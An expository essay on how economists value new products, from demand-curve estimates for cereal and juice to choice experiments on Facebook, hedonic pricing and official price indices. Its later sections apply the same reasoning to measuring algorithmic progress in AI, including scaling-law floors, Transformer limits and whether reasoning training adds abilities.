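Later work on the same industry gives the instruments some support. Nevo (2001), in *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, studied 25 leading brands in up to 65 American cities. In a simple version of his model, the average elasticity of demand was about 1.5 without instruments and 3.4 when his instruments were prices in other cities of the same region. He got nearly the same sensitivity to price when he replaced those prices with rough measures of local costs, including supermarket wages and population density. But he acknowledged that regional shifts in demand would invalidate both sets of instruments. He also expected fewer common shifts in demand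 for well-established brands, so his results are weaker evidence about a brand as new as Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios.

In his lecture slides *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, Nevo (2012) reported that most economists find Hausman's numbers too high, and asked whether they are. He listed advertising as a reason to question the instruments. He thought the dispute about competitors' prices had only a small effect on the result.

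### Two models of frozen juice

Hausman's estimates from different demand curves were all for one new brand. Diewert and Feenstra made a similar comparison using 19 varieties of frozen juice sold at a Chicago-area supermarket over 39 four-week periods. Two varieties arrived in the ninth period, and a third disappeared and came back twice. Diewert and Feenstra valued these changes first with a CES model and then with a quadratic model, in which the reservation price is finite.

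For the CES gain, they only had to estimate σ. They used a technique that Feenstra introduced in 1994. In a CES model, a product's share of spending is proportional to

a q^((σ−1)/σ),

where q is the quantity sold and a is how much buyers like the product. Taking the change in the logarithm of this share from one period to the next removes a, as long as tastes stay the same. Subtracting the same change for a reference product removes everything that affects all the products equally, such as total spending on juice. This leaves

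twice-differenced log share = ((σ − 1)/σ) × twice-differenced log quantity, plus an error.

The estimated slope was 0.849, so σ is 1/(1 − 0.849), or about 6.6. The standard error on the slope was only 0.006, and the equations fitted the data almost perfectly. The close fit is partly arithmetic, because a product's share of spending is calculated from the quantity sold. This version of the technique also assumes that quantities contain no errors.

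The quadratic model is much harder to estimate. Well-being is the square root of a sum with a term for every pair of products, including each product with itself, so 19 products require 190 coefficients. Diewert and Feenstra, who had 680 observations, simplified the model and added coefficients in stages, stopping at 111, when the calculation was becoming unstable. To find the reservation price of a missing product, they set its quantity to zero and calculated the price that the fitted model implied. The model fit the two new varieties well, but it explained only 28 percent of the variation in price for the one that came and went.

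The table shows the estimated change in buyers' well-being for a given amount of spending.

| Event | CES model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two varieties arrive | +0.83% | +0.13% |
| Third variety disappears | −0.4% | −0.25% |
| It returns | +0.49% | +0.30% |
| It disappears again | −0.44% | −0.12% |
| It returns again | +0.35% | +0.08% |

The sixfold gap in the previous section is for the two new varieties. An early version of the study put that ratio at more than five. In the other rows, the CES figure is between 1.6 and 4.4 times the quadratic one. The quadratic estimates are also less precise. The 95 percent interval for the first gain runs from 0.09 to 0.40 percent, compared with 0.75 to 0.91 percent for the CES model.

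Diewert and Feenstra had expected a smaller gap. For a given slope at the actual price, the quadratic demand curve lies between the straight line and the CES curve, so at elasticities this high the CES gain should not be much more than twice the quadratic one. But the two models gave different slopes even at the prices buyers actually paid, where demand was about three times as elastic in the quadratic model. The factor of six is roughly this factor of three times a factor of two for the shape of the curve at higher prices.

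The choice of model therefore affected both how demand was extrapolated to higher prices and the elasticity estimated from actual sales. A CES model uses a single σ for all 19 varieties. If demand for the new varieties is more elastic than that σ implies, the model will overstate what buyers gain from them, however precisely σ is estimated.

This undermines a shortcut in Diewert and Feenstra's draft of February 2019, which recommended that statistical offices calculate the CES gain and halve it. When demand is very elastic, half the CES gain is close to Hausman's straight-line estimate. Halving corrects for the shape of the curve at higher prices, but not for a wrong elasticity. For the two new juices, it would give a gain of about 0.42 percent, still more than three times the quadratic estimate. The published version of 2022 omits the recommendation and leaves statistical offices to choose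 between the CES model, which they could realistically use, and a more flexible model that would be difficult to estimate for most products.

### Larger innovations

New flavours of cereal and juice have close substitutes, so we can reasonably expect demand for them to fall to zero not far above the actual price. Estimating the gain is harder when a product is unlike anything that came before. In 1989 the economist Manuel Trajtenberg tried to do this for CT scanners, which use X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. He suspected that the further a new product is from existing ones, the steeper its demand curve and the larger the gain.

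Trajtenberg used a model in which each buyer picks the option with the highest value. That value depends on the option's price, its features, and a random term for the buyer's taste. According to Nevo, Trajtenberg's estimates implied that a higher price made buyers more likely to choose a scanner, because he had not separated the effect of price from the effects of demand. This could happen if, for example, expensive scanners were better in ways the model left out. Trajtenberg had to correct the estimated price effect before he could calculate any gain.

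The random term also makes the estimated gain from a new option positive even if the option is worthless. Each new option gives every buyer another random draw, and the best of three draws is on average better than the best of two.

Nevo illustrates this with an old example about commuters, half of whom drive to work while the other half take a red bus. The city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. In reality, half still drive and the bus passengers split between the two colours, so nobody is better off. In the simplest version of the model, called logit, each option gets a third of the commuters, and estimated average well-being rises from ln 2 to ln 3. If an economist adjusts the estimated appeal of the buses to match what commuters actually did, the estimate returns to ln 2. Data from before and after a launch can therefore remove some of the false gain, but they can't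 isolate the effect of the launch because other things may have changed at the same time.

Amil Petrin faced the same problem when he estimated the minivan's value to American car buyers. He added data on individual buyers to a model of this type and found that the results became more plausible, which he attributed to the model relying less on random taste. Knowing who bought minivans, not just how many people did, gives an economist a better idea of what those buyers would have chosen otherwise.

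Hausman also used his approach to estimate that by the late 1990s mobile phones were worth more than $25 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid. About 55 million phones were in use, and the average customer spent $588 a year, or roughly $32 billion in total. The surplus was therefore nearly 80 cents per dollar spent, compared with 46 cents for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. The phone estimate is far larger than the $78 million for the cereal mostly because people spent much more on phones. It is hard to believe that a third flavour of Cheerios was worth more than half as much per dollar spent as the mobile phone, which is another reason to suspect that the cereal estimate is too high.

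The estimate for phones depends even more on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Hausman found an elasticity so low that a constant-elasticity curve would make the gain infinite.

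## Asking people, pricing features, and official practice

Facebook has never charged its users, so economists can't use sales at different prices to fit a demand curve. But they can offer people money to stop using it and see how much it takes. The same approach works for almost any product that people already have.

### Paying people to go without

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked each American Facebook user in their sample to make a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. The sum varied from person to person, so the share who refused at each level gave a demand curve for access. To discourage careless answers, the researchers promised to carry out the choice of one user in every 200, and to pay only after checking that the person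 had stayed off Facebook. The median user needed $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the fall could be due to chance.

They also asked about giving up whole categories of online services, this time for a year and with no real money at stake. About 65,000 people answered. In a separate exercise, people saw short lists of possible losses and picked the worst and the least bad. Some losses were of services and others were cuts in income, so the results place the value of each service between two sums of money.

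| Loss for one year | Median payment needed, 2017 | Position in the ranking of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Email | $8,414 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | Between $10 and $100 |
| Video streaming | $1,173 | Between $10 and $100 |
| Online shopping | $842 | Between $100 and $500 |
| Music streaming | $168 | Between $10 and $100 |

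The two methods put products in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.91, but the amounts differ by a factor of at least 17 for search engines and at least 36 for maps. This is partly because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the ranking exercise is closer to measuring what they would pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that errors of this kind matter less for changes from year to year, because the same bias should appear in both years. That argument doesn't apply to a new good, because its value in the year before it existed was zero and the change is therefore the whole amount.

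In the same ranking, people placed a year without any breakfast cereal between losing $5 and losing $10 of income. Hausman estimated that Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios alone was worth 31 cents per person per year, which is at least 3 percent of the value people placed on all cereal. The brand had only 1.6 percent of cereal sales, and because shoppers can switch to other brands, losing it should take away less than 1.6 percent of that value. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though they come from different decades and very different methods.

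### From a payment to a reservation price

In *Experimental Economics and the New Commodities Problem*, Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019) worked out how to turn such answers into reservation prices. For example, the household that bought 6 units of a new product at $4 each, with demand q = 10 − p, had a consumer surplus of $18. That is the smallest payment it would accept to go without the product. It would also keep the $24 it now spends on the product, so it would have $42 more to spend on other things, or $7 for each unit it gave up. Diewert and colleagues call this $7 the compensation price.

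If the value of each further unit falls steadily from the reservation price of $10 to the market price of $4, the average is halfway between the two:

compensation price = ½ × (market price + reservation price).

Rearranging gives

reservation price = 2 × compensation price − market price,

or 2 × 7 − 4 = $10, which is correct. The formula is exact here because the demand curve is a straight line. With the constant-elasticity curve through the same point (σ = 2), the surplus was $24 and the true reservation price was infinite. The household would then have $48 to spend elsewhere, the compensation price would be $8, and the formula would give $12. It gives a finite reservation price whenever the payment is finite, whatever the shape of the curve.

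This matters less than it might seem, because the reservation price drops out of the result. When Diewert and colleagues put that price into a standard index of real consumption, the amount missing from the official figure is approximately the compensation price minus the market price, times the quantity. In the example that is (7 − 4) × 6 = $18, which is the same as the surplus. A statistician who knows the payment could therefore add it to consumption directly.

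They estimate the reservation price for the year before launch by adjusting the later one for inflation in other goods. This assumes tastes were the same in both years, which is more plausible if the statistician starts measuring soon after launch. They also say it is unclear how good the halfway approximation would be for truly novel products.

Ordinary gross domestic product (GDP) values a free service at its price, which is zero. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) proposed an extended measure that adds benefits, the B in its name. They pooled two years of answers from the Facebook experiment, which gave a median of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, and multiplied the annual figure by 202 million American users to get $102 billion. Adding that sum to GDP in 2017, and nothing in 2003, raises real growth over the period from 28.82 to 29.50 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage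 points a year from Facebook alone.

That calculation needs no reservation price. For a second one, they estimated the reservation price, at which nobody would have used the 2017 version of Facebook in 2003. Doubling the median payment gives $780 a year in 2003 dollars. They thought this was too low, because more than a fifth of users had refused $1,000 for a single month. Fitting a straight line to the answers gave $2,152 without the highest and lowest offers and $8,126 with them. The gain to users was $231 billion using $2,152 and $1,013 billion using $8,126. In both cases, they treated $506 as Facebook's price in 2017 and counted only the value above it. The same answers therefore support reservation prices that differ by a factor of ten, and the largest depends on what people did when offered $1,000.

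### Problems with the answers

The people who refuse every offer cause trouble even without a reservation price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is

1 / (1 + (p/m)^β),

where m is the median payment and β measures how quickly refusals become rarer as the offer rises. The average payment is the area under this curve. For large offers the share is close to (p/m)^(−β), so the area is finite only if β is greater than 1. A median of $42 and a fifth of users refusing $1,000 imply a β of about 0.44. The average user's valuation of Facebook would therefore be infinite, for the same reason that a demand curve with a constant elasticity below 1 has an infinite surplus.

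Nobody believes this, and researchers avoid it in two ways. One is to use the median, which a few extreme answers can't affect. But the median is zero for any product that fewer than half the sample uses, as Twitter's was in a laboratory study of Dutch students. The other is to stop counting at the highest offer. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) stops at $500 a month, although 12 percent of users turned that down. The paper calls the cut-off conservative, which is fair, but it makes the average depend on an amount the researchers chose.

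Hypothetical questions seem to understate how much people value Facebook. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, a conference talk, reported that people asked for more when the offer might be real. The opposite bias would be expected, since people can say they would refuse a hypothetical $10,000 without giving up any money. The talk also described a 13-country experiment, run with Facebook's owner Meta, in which one offer in 50 was real. The median was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. About 800 people were selected for real offers, and half of them had chosen to deactivate their accounts, so at least some of the demand curve comes from people who did so.

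The length of time is another problem, because people who give up a service for a month can put off some of what they would have used it for. In the first Facebook study, the median payment was 2.7 times as large for two weeks as for one, and 4.5 times as large for a month. So the second week cost more than the first, but later weeks did not keep getting more expensive. When asked hypothetically about a full year, people named about ten times the monthly figure. In the 2026 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a year without generative AI might cost users more than twelve times as much as a month. Neither figure measures how people would fare if they had never had the product.

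Network effects make that gap wider. In the laboratory study, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month and €0.18 to give up Skype, even though 71 percent of them used Skype. Students explained in interviews that everyone they knew organised their lives on WhatsApp. Someone who leaves on their own loses touch with the friends who stay. If everybody left at once, they would agree on some other app and lose much less, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 GDP-B paper. The new-goods problem concerns a world in which nobody has the product, and adding up the payments people would want for leaving on their own doesn't measure what they would lose in that world. Social media may be an especially bad case, because some people use it more than they would like and would still ask for money to stop.

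Adding up surplus across products is also difficult, because the total depends on how large a group of products the researcher takes away at once. A larger group leaves fewer substitutes. By 2025 the GDP-B project had surveyed 33,000 Americans about hundreds of things, including 264 ordinary purchases from eggs to health insurance. Nguyen (2025), in *GDP-B*, another conference talk, suggested that the total surplus from ordinary goods could be "anywhere between infinity and almost zero". You lose almost nothing if someone takes away one apple and you can have the one next to it, but you would die if you could not buy anything at all.

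The project added up the value of 24 categories of digital services, such as maps and social media, and got about $900 a month, or 18 percent of average income. This total accounts for switching within a category but not between categories. If people who lost social media would spend more time on messaging, losing both would be a bigger loss than the sum of losing each alone, so $900 may be too low. Nguyen's upper bound is $1,751, the value people put on their smartphones and computers. The project has since turned to AI tools, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates Americans' surplus from them at $183 billion a year in July 2026.

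### Pricing each feature

Statisticians usually handle better versions of existing products by a different method, hedonic pricing. It treats a product as a bundle of features and estimates a price for each. Suppose that shops sell three laptops in the first year:

| Laptop | Memory | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 GB | 256 GB | $500 |
| B | 16 GB | 256 GB | $600 |
| C | 16 GB | 512 GB | $680 |

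A and B differ only in memory, so an extra 8 GB of memory costs $100. B and C differ only in storage, so an extra 256 GB of storage costs $80. In the second year a laptop with 24 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage appears at $700. Nobody sold one like it in the first year, but its features would have cost $680 + $100 = $780. The price for a given quality has therefore fallen by about 10 percent. With real data, statisticians fit a regression to many models instead of comparing pairs, but the reasoning is the same.

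The $780 serves as a reservation price. If buyers care only about memory and storage, and could have bought the same amounts at those rates, nobody would have paid more than $780 for the new laptop in the first year. This is the easy case from earlier, in which a newcomer sells a cheaper version of something people could already get. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new model differs more from the old ones. For a laptop with 500 GB of memory, it would require a price for memory in amounts no buyer had ever considered.

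Suppose a second new laptop has the same memory and storage but also has wireless networking, which no earlier laptop had, and costs $760. The first-year data contain no price for wireless networking, but in the second year its price is $60, the difference between the two new models. A statistician could subtract that $60 and find the same 10 percent fall as before, but this treats wireless networking as if it had already been available for $60 in the first year. Some buyers might have been willing to pay $300 for it then, and they gained up to $240 when it arrived. Hedonic pricing leaves out that gain because it measures only what a feature sells for.

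The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the consumer price index, long considered hedonic pricing unworkable for smartphones because they acquire new features so often. It began using the method for them in January 2018, seven years after its British counterpart. The GDP-B researchers tried to value one smartphone feature directly. They asked Dutch students how much they would need to be paid to go without their phone's camera, and a lottery then decided which of them had to do so. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, the median answer was €68.13 a month, while a camera costs $20 to $35 to make. Adjusting the phone's price by the cost of the camera would miss nearly all of that value, though the students' answers have the same weaknesses as the ones about Facebook.

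### Evolutionary and revolutionary goods

The 2004 editions of the international manuals for consumer and producer price indices distinguish between the two laptop cases. They call a product evolutionary if it extends an existing one. Manufacturers typically make it on the same production lines with much the same inputs, so a statistician should in principle be able to adjust for the difference in quality. A revolutionary product differs substantially from anything before it and usually needs new production lines. The manuals describe adjusting for quality between a revolutionary product and an older one as virtually impossible.

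This definition depends on how a product is made, and buyers may group products differently. Whale-oil lamps, gaslight and the electric lightbulb had almost nothing in common as manufactured goods, but Bresnahan and Gordon describe them as successive reductions in the household's cost of "making light". If a statistician prices an hour of light instead of a lamp, the lightbulb counts as a large price cut for something people already bought. Besides lowering the price, the lightbulb freed people from trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and let them do things in the evening that they had previously done by day.

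The car is a harder case. Bresnahan and Gordon compare it with horses and railways on cost, speed, comfort, by-products and flexibility. Trains were fast, and horses could go anywhere at any time. The car's attributes all existed before, but no earlier product had combined them. A statistician who used a hedonic regression to add the price of a train's speed to the price of a horse's flexibility would be assuming that travellers could have bought the two together. So the method can fail even when none of a product's features is new. Whether a product counts as revolutionary depends on which features a statistician lists and whether buyers could have combined them in the amounts they wanted.

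### What statistical offices do

Statistical offices generally leave a new product out of a price index until it has two prices. In 1996 Bresnahan and Gordon wrote that the US consumer price index included no attempt to value new products and often added them many years late. Mobile phones, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1983 and entered the index in 1998.

When a price index adds a new product late, it leaves out the fall in price between the product's launch and its inclusion, which is often when prices fall fastest. Adding products sooner would capture that fall, but not the initial gain from having the product at all.

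In December 1996 a commission of five economists under Michael Boskin, appointed by the US Senate's finance committee, estimated that the consumer price index overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points. It attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and quality changes, which would compound to about 6 percent over a decade. The commission went through the index category by category, using existing studies where it could and its own judgement elsewhere, rather than estimating a reservation price for each new product. Its 0.6 also combines new products with better versions of old ones, so it does not measure the gain from new products alone.

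The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have since reviewed the index twice. In 2002 a panel under Charles Schultze could not agree on whether a cost-of-living index was the right goal, and did not recommend putting estimated reservation prices into the official figure. A second panel, reporting in 2022, focused on better data sources, such as retailers' sales records. Those records would help the Bureau of Labor Statistics notice new products sooner, but they contain no prices from before those products launched.

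The practical case against reservation prices is strong. Every category would need its own demand model or survey, and the index comes out monthly. Pensions and tax thresholds depend on the index, and the bureau does not normally revise the main index after publishing it. An official who had to choose between $2,152 and $8,126 for Facebook would be basing a public spending decision on two extreme offers in one experiment. Some products would also have an infinite reservation price under some plausible demand curves.

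The GDP-B researchers designed their measure partly to avoid this. A statistical office could publish the extra benefits in a separate account without recalculating GDP, and readers could decide how much to trust them. In *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) instead add an imputed value to the GDP and productivity accounts for digital services whose price does not reflect what they cost to produce. This fills a gap in measured output, which is a different quantity from what users would need to be paid to give up the services.

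## What it means that an older method could not get there at any compute

A statistician can be sure that a new product had no earlier price, because nobody sold it. It is harder to be sure that an older AI method would not reach an ability with any amount of compute, since nobody can run it with unlimited compute and see what happens. People who make this claim may mean any of four things:

1. The older method would get there eventually, but at an astronomical cost.
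2. Its performance levels off below the required standard.
3. A mathematical proof rules it out.
4. It lacks something other than compute, such as a way to receive images.

If the older method would need an astronomical amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is still finite. The other claims can make the gain infinite, but usually only under particular assumptions about what may change when someone scales up the older method.

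### An astronomical cost

In principle, a program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible game. The board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so spending one operation on each would take about 10¹⁴⁴ times as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. No computer will ever do this, but the compute required is finite.

Hernandez and Brown use brute-force search as the extreme case in their argument that new abilities account for more progress than measured efficiency gains do. Over a long enough period, algorithmic progress replaces brute force with methods whose running time grows much more slowly as problems get bigger. Suppose brute force takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a better algorithm takes n³. The better algorithm is about 10²⁴ times as fast when n is 100, and about 10²⁹² times as fast when n is 1,000. The speedup depends on the size of the problem, but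 at every size it is finite and can be calculated.

Neural networks rarely allow such calculations. Hernandez and Brown's 1,000-fold figure for scaling up DQN to play Go was a guess, offered as an illustration. They inferred from the brute-force case that efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears than afterwards, though they claimed only "some support" for this. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the starting point. Go programs before AlphaGo were already far better than brute force, so a gain measured from them would be much smaller.

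In valuing a new method, it may make little difference whether the older method would need an astronomical amount of compute to get the same result or could not get it with any amount. Similarly, the household with σ = 2 needed almost the same budget whether beef cost $400 a pound or was not on sale at all.

### A curve that levels off

In one of Hernandez and Brown's comparisons, the newer image classifier VGG-11 finished with higher accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy that both achieved. Its compute-equivalent gain at those levels was therefore below 1. Above AlexNet's final accuracy, the gain could not be calculated because AlexNet's curve had ended. But each curve followed one network of a fixed size through its training, and a larger AlexNet might have gone higher, so the plateau doesn't establish a limit on the method.

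To find out whether a method levels off, researchers train models of many sizes and fit a curve to the results. For language models they usually measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A common formula is

L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E, A and α are numbers estimated from the data. The second term shrinks toward zero as compute grows, so the loss approaches E but never falls below it. A floor on loss is a ceiling on performance.

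Part of the floor comes from the text itself, since no model could predict every next word. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect the floor to be the same for every design, and set it at 1.9 for both the LSTM and the Transformer. This makes the Transformer's advantage finite at every scale, because an LSTM with enough compute can reach any loss above 1.9. The Transformer's loss falls faster, with an exponent α of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold rise in its compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

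The two measured gains in the first version of the paper were 6.3 and 26. Epoch AI places them at 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The revised version has 7.9 and 29 at the same two levels of loss. People also quote much larger totals from this research, and those measure something else:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Final year | 2025 | 2023 |
| Training compute in that year | About 10²³ operations | About 1.3 × 10²² operations |
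| Gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer | 846 | 352 |
| Gain from a better balance of model size and data | Nearly 10 | 3.7 |
| Gain from everything else in the total | Between 2 and 3 | Between 2 and 3 |
| Total gain | 21,400 | 3,360 |

Epoch AI rounds the total of 21,400 to "over 20,000". Both totals compare an LSTM with a Transformer that has all the later improvements the researchers counted, so neither measures the gain from the change of design alone. They also refer to different years and amounts of compute. The first version gave 6,930 for 2023, so the revision roughly halved the estimate for that year.

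Both totals extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that the original LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and calls the extrapolation heroic. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

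They also tried floors between 1.6 and 2.2, which made much less difference. But giving both designs the same floor rules out an infinite gain by assumption. When they estimated the floor from the data, it came out close to 1.9 for each design, but they searched only between 1.3 and 2.2.

A much higher floor for the LSTM would be hard to rule out. Suppose we draw a second curve with a floor of 3.0 that matches the published LSTM curve's losses at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations. Between those two points, the curves differ by only about 0.005, on losses of around 5, which is too small a difference to notice in the experiments. A Transformer reaches a loss of 3.0 with about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An LSTM would need about 750 times as much compute to match it on the published curve, but would never reach that loss on the second curve, which would make the Transformer's gain infinite.

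There is some reason to expect an LSTM's floor to be higher, because it has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at earlier text directly. The training passages in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, so the experiments would not show whether an LSTM falls behind on long documents.

### The choice of threshold

The choice of performance level can determine the measured gain, since a gain can be finite at one level and infinite at a slightly higher one. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates how quickly the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy was falling. The last column of the table converts the paper's halving times into annual rates.

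| Share of images classified correctly | Time for required compute to halve | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 3-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | 250,000-fold |

Up to 84 percent, the choice of threshold changes the estimate only modestly. At 88 percent, close to the best results of the time, the estimate becomes absurd, because early models might not reach that level with any amount of compute. Better methods seem to have contributed little if the threshold is easy enough that more compute alone would have reached it, and almost everything if the threshold is hard.

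The paper's main statistical model also puts a ceiling on accuracy. It treats accuracy as the product of two factors, one that rises with compute and one that rises with the number of training images, and neither can exceed 1. With unlimited compute the first factor is 1, so accuracy equals the second. For the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the published estimates imply a ceiling of about 86 percent. Those methods could then reach 84 percent accuracy with enough compute, but could not reach 88 percent with any amount. However, the paper's confidence interval for the relevant estimate allows a ceiling anywhere from 77 to 91 percent, so 88 percent may have been within reach.

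The ceiling also depends on whether "any amount of compute" includes more data. According to the same estimates, about 28 times as many images would raise the ceiling to 88 percent without better methods. When Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012, they allowed for extra data as well as extra compute. Some plateaus appear only when the data is held fixed.

### When a proof rules it out

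A proof could settle, without extrapolation, whether an older method could get there at any compute. The best candidates for such a proof concern problems that seem to require many steps in sequence. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. A person can do this easily by following the instructions one by one and keeping track of the cups.

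A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, however long the list is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a network, if its internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems that a certain kind of shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, circuits of this kind can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length, so no such Transformer can either.

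Writing out the intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes down the position of the cups after each instruction and reads it back, each new line gives it another pass through all its layers. Later proofs show that with enough written steps, a fixed Transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the problem's length. Written reasoning therefore seems to unlock new abilities in the strictest sense.

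The proof is about lists of every length, though, and any real test has a longest question. Two successive rearrangements of the cups equal a single one, so a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds. If each round needs two layers, a hundred layers are enough for 2⁵⁰ instructions, or about 10¹⁵. Other serial problems, such as following an arbitrary computer program step by step, have no known shortcut of this kind. For these, the number of layers might have to grow in proportion to the number of steps, but a deep enough network still exists for each length.

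Scaling up a model usually includes adding layers. If layers can be added, the older method can solve the cup problem at any given length with a finite amount of compute, provided training finds the solution. The proofs don't guarantee that it will, because they only show which solutions a network could represent. They imply an infinite gain only if the number of layers is fixed and the method must succeed at every length.

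### A missing input or interface

A model that accepts only text cannot tell which of four people in a photograph is wearing a hat, because it never receives the image. More compute might improve its guesses about who wears hats, but if the test places the hat at random, it will be right a quarter of the time however much compute it has.

This is the clearest case of an infinite gain, but it too depends on what counts as the older method. Someone could turn a small photograph into a list of numbers giving the colour of each point, and the text-only model could read the list. A picture 100 points wide and 100 high would need 30,000 numbers. Learning to see this way would probably take a huge amount of compute, but the amount might be finite. Whether this counts as the same method is a judgement, much like deciding whether a product is evolutionary or revolutionary.

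Tools vary in the same way. With enough compute, a model could learn to do arithmetic without a calculator, at least for numbers of limited length. Compute cannot replace a search engine that supplies this morning's news, because that news did not exist when training ended.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes classes multimodality (handling images, sound and other kinds of data), tools and interfaces as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". He also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the training that lets models reason at length before answering. He lists the handling of long documents separately. The original Transformer could in principle read text of any length, but beyond a low limit its memory demands left the hardware almost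 idle. Byrnes thinks the techniques that solved this problem were very important, but he does not know how to quantify them.

A commenter on the post replied that the gains from RLHF and reasoning training can be quantified. A small model with these improvements can match a larger one without them, so the difference in compute is the gain. This is the usual method, and it works for any score the larger model can reach. But the commenter also wrote that reasoning training had made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they were "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. For those abilities, the comparison would require a model without reasoning training that is large enough to match one with it, and the commenter does not identify any.

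Byrnes answered that he had not meant to dismiss these changes, only to ask whether they explained two published claims of exponential growth in training efficiency. He thought they did not. The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Byrnes did not rule out a partial comparison for RLHF and the commenter did not claim to put a number on image input or tools.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cited an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute. They also described some innovations, including training models to follow instructions, as enabling new capabilities without making pretraining more efficient. The two claims are compatible if the tenfold figure is an average over tests that older models could already partly solve.

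### Whether reasoning training added abilities

Reasoning training is a hard case because the older model may already produce the right answer occasionally. In the usual procedure, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the starting model the base model.

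If the base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose training raises p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, from 1 to 60 percent. The base model then needs 100 attempts on average for each correct answer, and the trained model needs fewer than two, so training reduces the compute used to answer questions by a factor of 60. This factor is infinite only if the base model's p is zero.

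*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and can make it lose others.

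Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, because a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. So Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result also held for programming, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible.

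Their paper mentions a deeper difficulty, which is that even a program choosing tokens at random would find the right answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. For an answer of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would take about 10²³⁵⁰ attempts. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so its p is never zero. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving at least one problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of samples. Taken literally, this definition means that no training could expand capability on a problem with a finite written answer that fits within the model's limits.

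A gain can meet the definition if the software discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, which together account for 95 percent of the probability. An answer that requires a discarded token then has a probability of exactly zero, so a sampling setting can determine whether the gain is infinite.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes an argument that the usual training cannot produce outputs to which the base model gave zero probability. This is true, but it rules out little if every output has some probability. The practical obstacle is that training has nothing to reinforce when every sample for a problem is wrong, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts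 and training takes eight samples per round, the first success will take 125,000 rounds on average. The best hope is that practice on easier problems makes success on the hard one more likely.

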